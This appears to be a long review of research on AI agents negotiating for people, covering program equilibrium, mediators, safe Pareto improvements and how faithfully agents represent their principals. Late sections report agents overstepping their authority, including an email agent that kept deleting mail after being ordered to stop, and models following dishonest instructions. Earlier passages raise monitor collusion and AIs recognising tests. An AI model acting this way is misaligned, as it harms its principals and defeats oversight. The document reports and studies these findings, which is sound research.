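In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), the agents see only a number measuring how different they are. Each principal chooses a threshold, and their agent cooperates if the number is at or below it. In one example, both agents get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while an agent that defects alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. The number each agent sees is the difference between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If Ana lowers hers to 0.9, her agent defects 20 per cent of the time. But the agents are now less similar, so Ben's agent defects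 10 per cent of the time, and Ana's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. With the payoffs of the bicycle game, her gain from her own agent's defections would equal her loss from Ben's, so she would be indifferent between lowering her threshold and keeping it at 1.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that a single number measuring how much the agents differ is enough to sustain every individually rational outcome, if the measure is suitable. But neural networks that started from random settings and repeatedly adapted to each other generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation after training that rewarded them for cooperating with copies of themselves and defecting against random opponents.

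More cautious agents need to know more about each other before they cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a set of eight programs with different amounts of information about their opponents, from none (0) to complete (1). When programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 per cent sure of facing a suitable partner, full cooperation was impossible at an information level of 0.47, but every simulated population reached it at 0.48. Programs that required certainty needed complete information. Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a warning, because an AI system that is supposed to report another's misconduct could use the same information to collude with it.

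### Handing the choice to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that players may let choose their actions. It can produce cooperation without either agent reading the other's code. A punishing mediator works much like the matching program. If Ana and Ben both delegate to it, it concedes for both. If only Ben does, it holds out on his behalf, which gives Ana a reason to delegate too.

With many players, punishing someone who doesn't delegate also harms those who do. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a restaurant-booking platform. If one customer chooses their own restaurant, a punishing mediator sends everybody else to the same place to crowd them out.

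With the Pareto mediator that McAleer and colleagues propose, each player submits an action and says whether the mediator may change it. The mediator calculates what everyone would get from the submitted actions, then looks for the actions that give the delegating players the highest total payoff without leaving any of them worse off than the submitted actions would. It doesn't change the actions of players who didn't delegate, and it doesn't punish anyone.

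In the version of the bicycle game that has the structure of Chicken, the mediator changes only one row.

| Ana submits | Ben submits | Without the mediator | If both delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| concede | concede | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| concede | hold out | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| hold out | concede | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| hold out | hold out | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both delegate, submitting "hold out" is the dominant strategy. Both submit it, and the mediator turns the collapse into a sale worth 3 to each. In the prisoner's dilemma, it likewise replaces payoffs of 2 each with 3 each. However, Ana can still refuse to delegate and commit to holding out, so a credible threat still gives her an advantage in Chicken.

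McAleer and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, delegating an action to this mediator is never worse than taking that action directly. They also show that if both players delegate in an equilibrium without randomization, their total payoff is at least as high as in any such equilibrium of the original game. The mediator guarantees delegating players at least what the submitted actions would have given them, but with more than two players, one of them might have gained more by staying out while the others delegated.

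They compared the two mediators in simulations with agents that learned by trial and error. In random games with two players and two actions, the punishing mediator could do as well as the Pareto mediator, but it fell further behind as the number of players or actions grew. In Cleanup, a game in which two agents eat apples and have to clean a river to keep the apples growing, the agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time. They never learned to delegate to the punishing one, because when one agent tried it, the other usually didn't, and the punishment hurt both.

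Another simulation used restaurant reviews from Yelp to test what happens when the mediator misjudges people's preferences. When its estimates were accurate, the Pareto mediator achieved nearly the same total as a central planner that assigned everyone a table. When customers' private tastes mattered more than the estimates, it did much better than the planner, which often sent people to restaurants they didn't like. With the mediator, customers could avoid this by not delegating. The simulated customers didn't try to mislead the mediator about what they wanted, though real principals might.

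### When the agents are language models

Another agent can't read a language model in the way Tennenholtz imagined, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers whose effects nobody can easily trace. One way round this is to let the model write an ordinary program that plays on its behalf. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models can understand such programs. The models had to say whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the names of the strategies were hidden, and 84 per cent when all the names in the code were scrambled. Newer models are probably better at this, but an agent that misreads one program in eight would be easy to exploit.

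Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds. They told some agents to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents, and the honest ones lost only a moderate amount to the others. In a simulation of which types would spread, based on the average payoffs, the honest and the deceptive types could each take over a population in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the plain payoff maximizers always won in a more complex coin-collecting game. The programs also read their opponents' code less after the first round, so much of the cooperation may have come from familiar strategies for repeated games, such as tit for tat, rather than from program equilibrium.

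Reading an agent's program helps only if that program makes the decision. Ana could show Ben the matching program and then run one that always holds out. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can secretly change what their programs do, the only outcomes left (without randomization) are the equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents would hold out again.

Testing Ana's agent beforehand wouldn't necessarily help Ben. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests deter cheating only if the agent can't distinguish them from actual deals, which is doubtful for AI systems that recognise when they are being tested. It would be better to have a computer that neither side controls run both programs and carry out their decisions. Cryptographic attestation, which certifies what software a machine is running, might provide part of this arrangement.

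### Too many equilibria

Folk theorems show that good outcomes are possible but don't predict which one will occur. Suppose Ana and Ben each submit a program that trades at €185 if the other program is identical to it and walks away otherwise. This pair of programs is an equilibrium, but so is the same pair with any other price between €150 and €220. If Ana's program specifies €210 and Ben's specifies €160, there is no sale, even though each program can read the other perfectly.

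Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that players need much coordination to choose the same equilibrium, and suggest that they talk before signing a contract. Similarity between players can also narrow the choice of equilibrium. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that, in a class of symmetric games that includes the standard prisoner's dilemma, there is only one Pareto-optimal equilibrium under reasonable measures of how different the players are, and it gives both players the same payoff. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, the eight programs had equilibria with full, partial and no cooperation. When the programs could read each other completely and the more successful ones spread, every population ended up cooperating fully.

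These results are less useful when the two sides want different things. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two AI assistants trying to schedule a meeting. One slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. Each principal expects the other's assistant to give way to a program that never budges, so each submits a program that insists on the slot that principal prefers. The meeting doesn't take place, and both principals get 0.

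A fair lottery between the two favourite slots would have been better for both principals, but neither would have agreed to it beforehand because each expected to get their own way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe the same obstacle in the game of Chicken. They look instead for agreements that leave both players better off however they would have played the original game.

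## Agreements that help every principal however the agents would have played

In one version of Chicken, an agent that dares gets 5 if the other swerves, and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. If both dare, each loses 9. Ana and Ben, whose agents are about to play, could agree to toss a coin to decide which agent dares and which swerves. Each would then get 3 on average. But each may refuse because they expect to get 5 without the agreement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that even a principal who doubts they will get 5 may hide it, because claiming to expect 5 is a way of telling the other side to swerve.

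No outcome gives both principals 5, so they can't agree on an outcome. They might still agree to change the game if the change would leave neither of them worse off, whichever outcome the agents would have reached without it. Such a change is called a safe Pareto improvement. In the prisoner's dilemma, a binding agreement to concede is enough, because both agents would otherwise hold out. Chicken is harder because nobody knows which outcome the agreement has to improve on.

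### An army that stays at home

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea with a story about two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each can demand the desert or yield it, with or without an army.

| | demand, armed | yield, armed | demand, unarmed | yield, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **demand, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
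| **yield, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **yield, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

*The first country chooses the row, and its payoff comes first.*

Each country does better with either armed option than with either unarmed one, whatever the other country does, so both arm. That leaves the four outcomes at the top left, which form a game of Chicken. Each country hands the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts more than its own, and neither country can predict what the representatives will do.

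The countries can jointly tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and choose only between the two unarmed actions. If both representatives then demand the desert, each country gets 1, but the representatives must treat that outcome as if it were worth −3. The unarmed game then looks to them exactly like the armed one, so they should play it the same way. If they would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In the other three cases, the countries get what they would have got anyway.

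The agreement depends on the false −3. If the representatives valued two unarmed demands at their true worth of 1, demanding would be dominant, because it would earn 1 instead of 0 if the other country demanded and 2 instead of 1 if it yielded. Both would demand, and a country that had expected to get the desert for 2 would be left with 1. The owners in the theory of strategic delegation also gave their managers the wrong goals, but they did it to change how the other side behaved, whereas the wrong goal here keeps everyone's behaviour the same.

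How much the countries gain depends on how often they would otherwise have gone to war. With Oesterheld and Conitzer's payoffs, there is one equilibrium in which each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out one time in sixteen, and the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

Each instruction must apply only if the other country gives the matching one. Otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs that read each other's code can sustain such an agreement as a program equilibrium, provided that default play gives each side at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

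### Two assumptions about how agents play

The argument about the desert uses no probabilities, but it needs two assumptions. The first is that agents never play a strictly dominated action, and that deleting such an action doesn't change how they play the rest of the game. Game theorists have rarely questioned this for games played once. It becomes implausible if the agents meet repeatedly or can make their own commitments, since cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is strictly dominated in a single round but can be sensible over many.

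The part about deletion is a stronger assumption than it seems. An agent that prefers whichever action beats the most alternatives would violate it, and so might a language model swayed by an option nobody would choose. We also cannot extend the assumption to actions that are only weakly dominated, meaning never better than another action and sometimes equally good. The order in which we delete those actions can change which outcomes remain, so two orders could lead to contradictory predictions.

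The second assumption is that agents play isomorphic games the same way. Two games are isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by renaming the actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant. As in the delegation game, rescaling payoffs this way doesn't change anyone's preferences, so an agent that considers only payoffs has no reason to treat the two games differently.

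People consider more than payoffs. Schelling observed that they often coordinate on whichever option stands out, and renaming the options can change which one that is. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating any context that matters as part of the game, which protects the assumption by excluding pairs of games whose contexts differ. Language models are most likely to cause trouble through their sensitivity to wording, because a model that bargains hard over "the price" may give way over "option B". One could test this by giving the same agents many pairs of isomorphic games with different wording and counting how often their choices match.

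The second assumption also needs careful wording to avoid contradicting itself. Rock-paper-scissors keeps the same structure when every move is shifted along by one, so that rock matches paper. If agents had to respect every such matching, an agent that plays rock would also have to play paper in the same game. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore require only that some matching holds. To show that agents could satisfy both assumptions, they imagine representatives who each own a book with one page for every possible structure. A representative crosses out the dominated actions, finds the page for the remaining game, and follows the recommendation there.

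Comparisons of this kind can be chained. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider someone who decides which game others will play, such as a marketplace designer. They compare three versions of Chicken. The second removes a dominated action from the first, and the third doubles the second's payoffs and adds 4 to each. If agents play the first two alike and the last two alike, both players do better in the third than in the first, so the designer can choose the third without predicting any equilibrium.

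Deciding whether one game safely improves on another is computationally hard when the assumptions about which games resemble each other can be arbitrary. But for the two assumptions used here, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a few simple rules, such as chaining, are enough to find every safe improvement those assumptions imply.

### Promises that outsiders can check

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) regard verification as the weak point of agreements that alter an agent's preferences, because it requires detailed insight into how the agent decides. A country can see whether its neighbour has sent an army, for example, but not whether the neighbour's representative dreads an unarmed clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld look instead for promises that others can check by watching what happens, which a court or the fear of a bad reputation could then enforce.

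The simplest promise is to give up an action. Alice, a lawyer, is negotiating a contract with Bob, who isn't one. Whatever Bob does, Alice gains by hiding loopholes in the fine print, so Bob insists on a simple contract that limits the damage, and both lose the benefits of a more flexible one. If Alice publicly promises not to add loopholes, Bob has no reason to insist. They still have to haggle over their demands, but in a game with the same structure in which every outcome is worth 1 more to each of them. (In the paper's payoffs, Bob is then exactly indifferent between the two kinds of contract, so the example needs him to lean slightly towards the flexible one.)

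Alice could have used her power to commit more selfishly, by announcing the terms that suit her best. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that someone who expects the other side to punish unfair commitments does better with one that leaves the other side no worse off. In experiments where one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can only accept or refuse, people often settle on an equal split, even though a responder who cared only about money would accept even a tiny share.

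Sauerberg and Oesterheld's second kind of promise uses a token game. The players first promise which real actions they will take after each possible pair of tokens. Each player then secretly writes down a token, and both reveal their tokens at the same moment. The tokens determine the outcome only because of these promises. Nobody has to alter an agent's preferences, and the principals could even play the token game themselves.

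This works when the original game contains good outcomes that the agents would never reach by themselves. Suppose two countries dispute a seaway, and by default the first may end up with 5 and the second with 0. Other outcomes are worth 8 to one country and −1 to the other, but the agents won't reach them because they involve dominated actions. If the countries draw lots, giving the first a two-thirds chance of getting the 8 and the second a one-third chance, they average 5 and 2. They can therefore promise to draw lots this way whenever their agents play the tokens that stand for 5 and 0. On average, the second country then gains 2 and the first loses nothing.

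### Chicken with a third option

In their later paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the players pay each other. They take the game that Ana and Ben could not agree on and add a third action for Ben, Concede, which gives Ana 8 and Ben 0.

| Ana | Ben dares | Ben swerves | Ben concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Ben's agent would never concede, because swerving always gives it more. But conceding produces a total of 8, while no other outcome has a total above 6. If Ana can pay Ben, there are 2 extra points to share. The token game uses them as follows:

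| Ana's token | Ben's token: dare | Ben's token: swerve |
|---|---|---|
| dare | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| swerve | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

A payoff of $v$ in the original game becomes $0.5v + 2.5$ in the token game, which is halfway between $v$ and 5. The token game therefore has the same structure as the original without Concede, and neither player does worse in any outcome. If Ana would have got her 5, she still gets it. If she was wrong about Ben, she loses 2 instead of 9.

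Real actions and payments have to produce each of these payoffs. After "dare" from Ana and "swerve" from Ben, Ana actually dares and Ben concedes, which gives them 8 and 0. Ana then pays Ben 3, which leaves 5 and 3. After the opposite tokens Ben again concedes and Ana pays 5, and after two swerves she pays 4. If both tokens are "dare", the players draw lots. With probability 5/12 both really dare, and with probability 7/12 both swerve, so each averages

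$$\tfrac{5}{12}(-9) + \tfrac{7}{12}(3) = -2.$$

Promising a real chance of a crash helps discourage the agents from daring. In the original game's mixed equilibrium, each agent dares one time in six and averages about 2.67. If the players cut the loss in a crash from 9 to 2 and changed no other payoff, each agent would dare two times in five. The chance of a crash would rise from about 3 per cent to 16 per cent, and the average would fall to 2.2. The token game also raises the reward for swerving, so the agents still dare one time in six, and each averages 3.83.

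The promise is hardest to keep when both tokens are "dare". Both principals would then rather skip the lottery and swerve, and a court is unlikely to force a crash on two parties who want to avoid it. If the agents expect their principals to skip the lottery, two dares are worth 3 to each side, and daring is never worse than swerving. The commitment therefore has to hold even when everyone who made it wants to drop it.

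### Burning, paying and betting

Transfers can help even if the game has no dominated action to exploit. Sauerberg and Oesterheld take Chicken without Concede and raise Ana's payoff from 5 to 6 when she dares and Ben swerves. That outcome now has the highest total, 7. The players can use it after other tokens too, with payments that raise Ana's payoffs and leave Ben's unchanged. Two swerves then give her 3.6 instead of 3, and a crash gives her −6 instead of −9. Ben never gains, so he has no particular reason to sign.

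Players can also promise to destroy some of their own payoff, which economists call burning money. Suppose one outcome gives the first player 4 and the second 0, and the token game has to change these payoffs to 5 and 0 to keep its structure. There may be no combination of actions that gives exactly those payoffs. If some combination gives 5 to each, the players can choose it and the second player can burn 5. In a two-player game where tokens alone achieve nothing, adding the ability to burn money can benefit only one of the players.

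Burning is wasteful, and an outsider might pay for what the players would otherwise destroy. Without Concede, the payoffs in Ana and Ben's original game total 6 in every outcome except the crash, where they total −18. Ana and Ben could promise never to crash. If both agents chose the "dare" token, they would both swerve instead, and each player would pay 12 to whoever holds a certain security. Each would still end up with −9, as in a crash, so the agents would have the same reasons as before to dare or swerve.

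Ana and Ben sell this security beforehand. A buyer who expects the mixed equilibrium puts the chance of two dares at 1 in 36, so the 24 points are worth 2/3 of a point. Ana and Ben split the price, which raises their expected total from 5⅓ to 6, the highest possible. They are in the position of an insurer, receiving a fixed sum now and paying out if things go badly. The buyer also has a reason to insist that they keep the promise, which nobody had with the lottery over a crash.

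But the buyer would profit from a clash, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume the buyer can't influence play. The price must stay hidden until the game ends, because it reveals how likely an outsider thinks a clash is. They also assume that players can transfer any amount of payoff between them without loss, which is more realistic for two companies than for two people selling a bicycle.

### How often such agreements exist

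Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine actions per player and looked for safe improvements of each kind. To compare the improvements within a game, they removed dominated actions and treated all remaining outcomes as equally likely.

| What the players can promise | Some improvement exists | Both players can gain | Both prefer the same improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
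| to alter their agents' preferences | 6.4% | 6.4% | 97% |
| to follow tokens | 9.0% | 8% | 61% |
| to follow tokens and burn payoffs | 10.6% | 8% | 61% |
| to follow tokens and pay each other | 46.3% | 13% | 37% |

*The last column gives a share of the games in which both can gain.*

The first column shows a large advantage for payments, but in 71 per cent of the games where they help, only one player can gain. If we count only games where both can gain, payments raise the share from 8 to 13 per cent, a useful increase, though most random games still offer no such gain. The figures depend on what we assume about the agents. If they also avoid actions that some random mixture of other actions would beat, tokens alone help in 13.5 per cent of games instead of 9.0. Larger games contain dominated actions less often, and real negotiations don't have random payoffs, so these percentages are better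 for comparing methods than for predicting how often people could use one.

Insisting on safety also rules out some agreements that would benefit both principals on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which the agents end up with either 4 and 0 or 0 and 4, while a dominated pair of actions would give 3 to each. If the two outcomes are equally likely, each principal averages 2, so both would do better with a guaranteed 3. That isn't a safe improvement, because one of them would otherwise have got 4, and no safe improvement averages 3 for both. Principals who agree on the probabilities can therefore do better on average by comparing expected payoffs than by insisting on safety.

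### Choosing among several improvements

Ana and Ben have other ways to use the 2 points that Concede makes available. They could add 1 to every payoff instead of moving it halfway towards 5. If Ana is confident of winning, she prefers adding 1, because she would get 6 instead of 5. If she fears a crash, she prefers moving the payoffs halfway, because she would lose 2 instead of 8. They could also add 2 to all of Ana's payoffs and nothing to Ben's, or the reverse. All of these are safe improvements, so they have to bargain over which one to adopt, and they could fail at that too.

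Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge the difficulty but think it is less serious than the original one. A principal can offer to accept whichever improvement the other side demands, as long as nobody could safely improve on it. In a dispute like the one over the desert, every such improvement removes the war, so even the more accommodating side gains. If the game is symmetric, a symmetric improvement is also an obvious choice.

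DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for programs that can read each other. Each principal submits a default program together with a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. The programs work out what the defaults would do against each other. If the result is inefficient and both rules give the same replacement, the programs use it. Otherwise they follow the defaults. In the scheduling dispute, where each assistant insisted on its own principal's favourite slot, these programs could move the meeting to the third slot, which is worth 1 to each principal instead of 0.

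DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a principal never expects to lose by adding some renegotiation rule to a given default, if they are sure that the other side won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate, even if that looks weak. This means that when no renegotiation takes place, the other program treats theirs exactly as it would treat the default alone. The assumption is plausible for programs whose authors have nothing to gain from such punishment, but it could fail if the other principal wanted a reputation for never reopening a deal.

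They also prove that, under similar assumptions, a principal never loses by accepting renegotiation down to the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. Both principals can therefore count on that minimum without first agreeing on a particular improvement. The minimum is 1 each in the scheduling dispute, but the guarantee can be far less useful elsewhere. When Ana and Ben divide the €70 between their price limits, every price is efficient, including the two that leave one of them with nothing. The minimum is therefore zero for both, which is what they would get without a sale. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that in general the guarantee can't be any higher, because principals with sufficiently optimistic beliefs may still fail to agree on anything better.

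### Bargaining with a safety net

An agreement is safe only if it does not change the agents' default behaviour. The renegotiation result compares programs with the same default, but principals also choose the default, and they may choose a tougher one if they know a clash will have mild consequences.

In the scheduling dispute, a principal facing a stubborn opponent gets 1 by giving way and, without renegotiation, 0 by insisting, so there is a reason to give way. If both sides know that a clash will move the meeting to the third slot, a principal who insists also gets at least 1, and gets 3 if the other side gives way. Both might then always insist and meet in the third slot, for a total of 2. If one of them had given way, the total would have been 4. Each still gets the guaranteed minimum, but together they could do worse than they would have without renegotiation.

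The false −3 in the desert and the chance of a real crash in the token game are meant to prevent this by keeping a clash as unattractive to the agents as it was before. The token game does this with real losses. The desert case works only if the representatives follow an instruction to bargain as if a harmless outcome were a disaster, and a language model that can infer the outcome is harmless may not do so.

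## How faithfully an agent represents its person

Some safe Pareto improvements work only if an agent bargains for something its principal doesn't want. Most people simply want an agent to do what they would have done with more time and patience. Suppose Ana would rather not sell her bicycle to a dealer, and would never lie about its condition. Her agent could fail her because it doesn't know how she feels about dealers. It could know everything it needs and still let Ben talk it down to €151. It could also fail her by telling Ben that the rusty chain is new, even if that gets her €215, more than she hoped for.

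An agent can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Individual alignment, for example, compares preferences over outcomes, so it would not reflect the lie unless we treated honesty as part of the outcome.

### What an agent learns in five minutes

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an agent knows about its person after a short interview. Employees in six offices of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, each brought in a book they wanted to give away. They chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. Each then sent a Claude agent onto an open trading floor, where it pitched their book, haggled with other people's agents and tried to bring back a summer read its person would enjoy. (In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an earlier experiment, the interview also set asking prices and a negotiating style.)

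Participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check the agents' guesses. On average, an agent put 61 per cent of the 45 possible pairs of books in the same order as its person, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though it is still closer to chance than to a perfect match. If we assume that people's liking for the books falls evenly from the first to the tenth, the agents' individual alignment is roughly 0.4, on a scale where unrelated preferences score 0.29.

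The percentage also weights every pair equally. An agent that confuses a person's eighth and ninth choices does little harm, but one that mistakes their ninth choice for their first gets them a book they won't read.

The agents traded well once they were on the floor. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their participants. A simple model shows why this is plausible. Suppose an agent has to choose between two books. It is right about which one its person prefers with probability $k$, and it gets the book it is after with probability $t$. The person then receives the book they prefer with probability

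$$kt + (1-k)(1-t),$$

where the second term covers an agent that goes after the wrong book and fails to get it. With $k = 0.61$ and $t = 0.9$, the result is 0.59. Perfect trading would raise it only to 0.61, but ten more points of knowledge ($k = 0.71$) would raise it to 0.67. Better trading helps so little because a skilled trader also gets the wrong book more reliably. If the agent knew nothing about its person, skill would make no difference at all.

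Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions. The model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. Toughness helped a little, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books lower in their person's ranking so that every agent could get one. The event was meant to leave everyone with something to read, and many employees might have given up a place or two for a colleague. A ranking of books can't show that willingness, so judging by the ranking alone makes it look as if these agents let their people down.

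The participants worked at an AI company, so they probably knew how to talk to Claude. They were swapping free books, so a mistake did them little harm. Someone selling a flat might explain what they want less clearly and would lose more from a mistake.

Preference elicitation means finding out what somebody wants by asking them, and a complete answer takes many questions. Ten books can be ranked in 3,628,800 orders. A yes-or-no answer can't be relied on to rule out more than half of the remaining orders, so a full ranking may take at least 22 questions. Finding only the favourite takes nine comparisons. Open conversation can be much faster, because a remark like "no more Scandinavian crime" settles many pairs at once, but then the agent has to guess whether it applies to a Norwegian family saga. Many of the answers in a full ranking would also go unused, since an agent never gets the chance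 to trade for most of the books. Asking during the trading, about a book that somebody is offering, takes fewer questions, provided the person is there to answer.

### The same model in different hands

In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had participants in an experimental marketplace write prompts for AI agents, which then negotiated on their behalf. All the agents used the same model, but according to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), their results varied more than when people negotiated with one another. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) likewise describes the agents' results as inheriting and amplifying the differences between the people they represented.

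This may be because a prompt is harder to correct than a conversation. A seller who negotiates for herself and starts too low can notice that the buyer is eager and stop conceding. If she has instead told an agent to "be friendly and get it sold", it may follow that instruction in every message, however eager the buyer sounds.

The wider spread doesn't show whether the agents were faithful. If Ana wants the bicycle out of her hallway by Friday and Ben enjoys haggling, two faithful agents should get them different results. But two sellers who want the same thing may also get different results because one is better at writing prompts. That would be a failure of knowledge, even though the agent followed its prompt fully. Distinguishing the two cases requires information about what each person wanted that is separate from their prompt, such as Anthropic's rankings.

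The large effect of prompts here is compatible with Project Swap's finding that the model mattered more. With a single model, differences between results can come only from people's prompts and from chance. Project Swap compared the effect of new instructions with that of a new model, and researchers wrote the instructions for its reruns, presumably all competently.

### Advice or delegation

People can delegate only part of a negotiation. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of help in a bargaining game with 243 participants in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and nobody could see the others' values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. If both accepted, one was chosen at random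 to make the trade. Participants' bonuses depended on how much they gained.

Everyone played three games in random order, each with a different assistant. The adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move that the player had drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. Players could choose not to use the assistant on any turn. The game fixes what each chip is worth to each player, so the experiment tests how well the assistants pursue a known goal, without requiring them to work out anyone's preferences.

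| Assistant | Would choose it again | Change in the group's result | Joint gain per trade, AI-assisted offers | Joint gain per trade, players' own offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.006 | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 | 3.29 | 3.11 |

*The group's result is the share of the highest possible total gain that the three players achieved. Groups without AI had reached 0.537 in an earlier study. The remaining 21% wanted no assistant.*

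Players liked the adviser best, often because it left them in control, but their groups did best with the delegate. The gain from delegation is only suggestive, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing three assistants (from $p = 0.033$ to $p = 0.10$). Whichever assistant they had, more than a quarter of the players never used it for a proposal.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a human filter. The model proposed better swaps than people did, but players with an adviser or a coach changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to cautious trades, such as one chip for one chip. By their own figures, this explains only part of the difference. The AI-assisted offers that other players accepted were nearly as good with an adviser as with a delegate, and about as numerous. The gap was larger for the offers that players made by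 themselves, which were much better in the games with delegates. Zhu and colleagues think the delegates' offers improved everybody else's. Players may have copied them, but the players who kept making their own offers may also have been the better ones. Time pressure complicates the comparison too, because the model took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn, which left players less time to consider its advice.

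All-agent groups reached 0.595 in simulation, no better than groups in which people decided for themselves when to delegate. There is therefore no evidence here that removing people altogether would help.

The filter did harm because the assistant had nothing to learn from the player. But a Project Swap agent gets 39 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, so a person who overrules it will often be correcting a mistake. Preferring an adviser may therefore be sensible for most of what people would delegate in real life, even if it doesn't help when only the value of coloured chips matters.

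### What people ask for and what they would permit

Delegation can also make it easier for people to get a result without specifying the means. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues paid participants more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95 per cent were honest when they made the reports themselves, compared with about three quarters when they wrote explicit rules for a machine that reported for them. Others could only choose a goal for the machine, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, which let them get a false report without telling the machine to lie. Of these, just 12 to 16 per cent were honest.

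In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. They didn't consistently ask the models for more cheating than they asked of people, but the models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicitly banning cheating in that particular task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models included GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and newer models may refuse more often.

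These results make it harder to say what a faithful agent would do. The machine should report the true roll if the standard is how people behave when they act for themselves, but it should lie for most of them if the standard is what they chose on the scale. A person who asks for profit hasn't said anything about lying, and may have picked the vague instruction for that reason. An agent can't resolve this by learning more about the person's wishes, because the person may want the money without having asked for the lie. Limits on lying have to come from explicit rules, some of them set by other people.

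Agents also break limits that people have stated clearly. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction apparently dropped out of the model's working memory as it tried to fit in all the mail. The agent started deleting emails and continued after she ordered it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to end it. SmarterArticles also reports a study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 per cent of cases.

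### Secrets and consent under pressure

Nobody was pushing Yue's agent to misbehave, but the other side in a negotiation often has a reason to. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) presents SovereignNegotiation-Bench as a test of the duties a human agent would owe a client. It contains 252 situations, including refunds, medical bills and sublets, and the other side plays each one with seven different tactics. The agent's instructions set two prices. It may accept anything better than the first on its own, must never accept anything worse than the second, and must ask its principal about anything in between. It also knows private facts that don't belong in the deal, and in some situations it holds documents it may share only with consent.

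To succeed, an agent must reach a permitted deal if there is one and walk away if there isn't. It must also stay within its authority and keep the private facts, its principal's weaknesses and the price limit secret. A program checks these conditions from the record of the negotiation, so the score doesn't depend on another language model's judgment.

Liu tested 17 models that anyone can download. The best succeeded in 75 per cent of negotiations and the worst in 6 per cent. A simple program with fixed rules succeeded in 92 per cent, though Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the test was built. The models that closed the most deals also tended to represent their principals best, but 48 per cent of all agreements involved at least one breach. Someone who judged the agents only by whether they reached a deal would have counted the agreements with breaches as successes.

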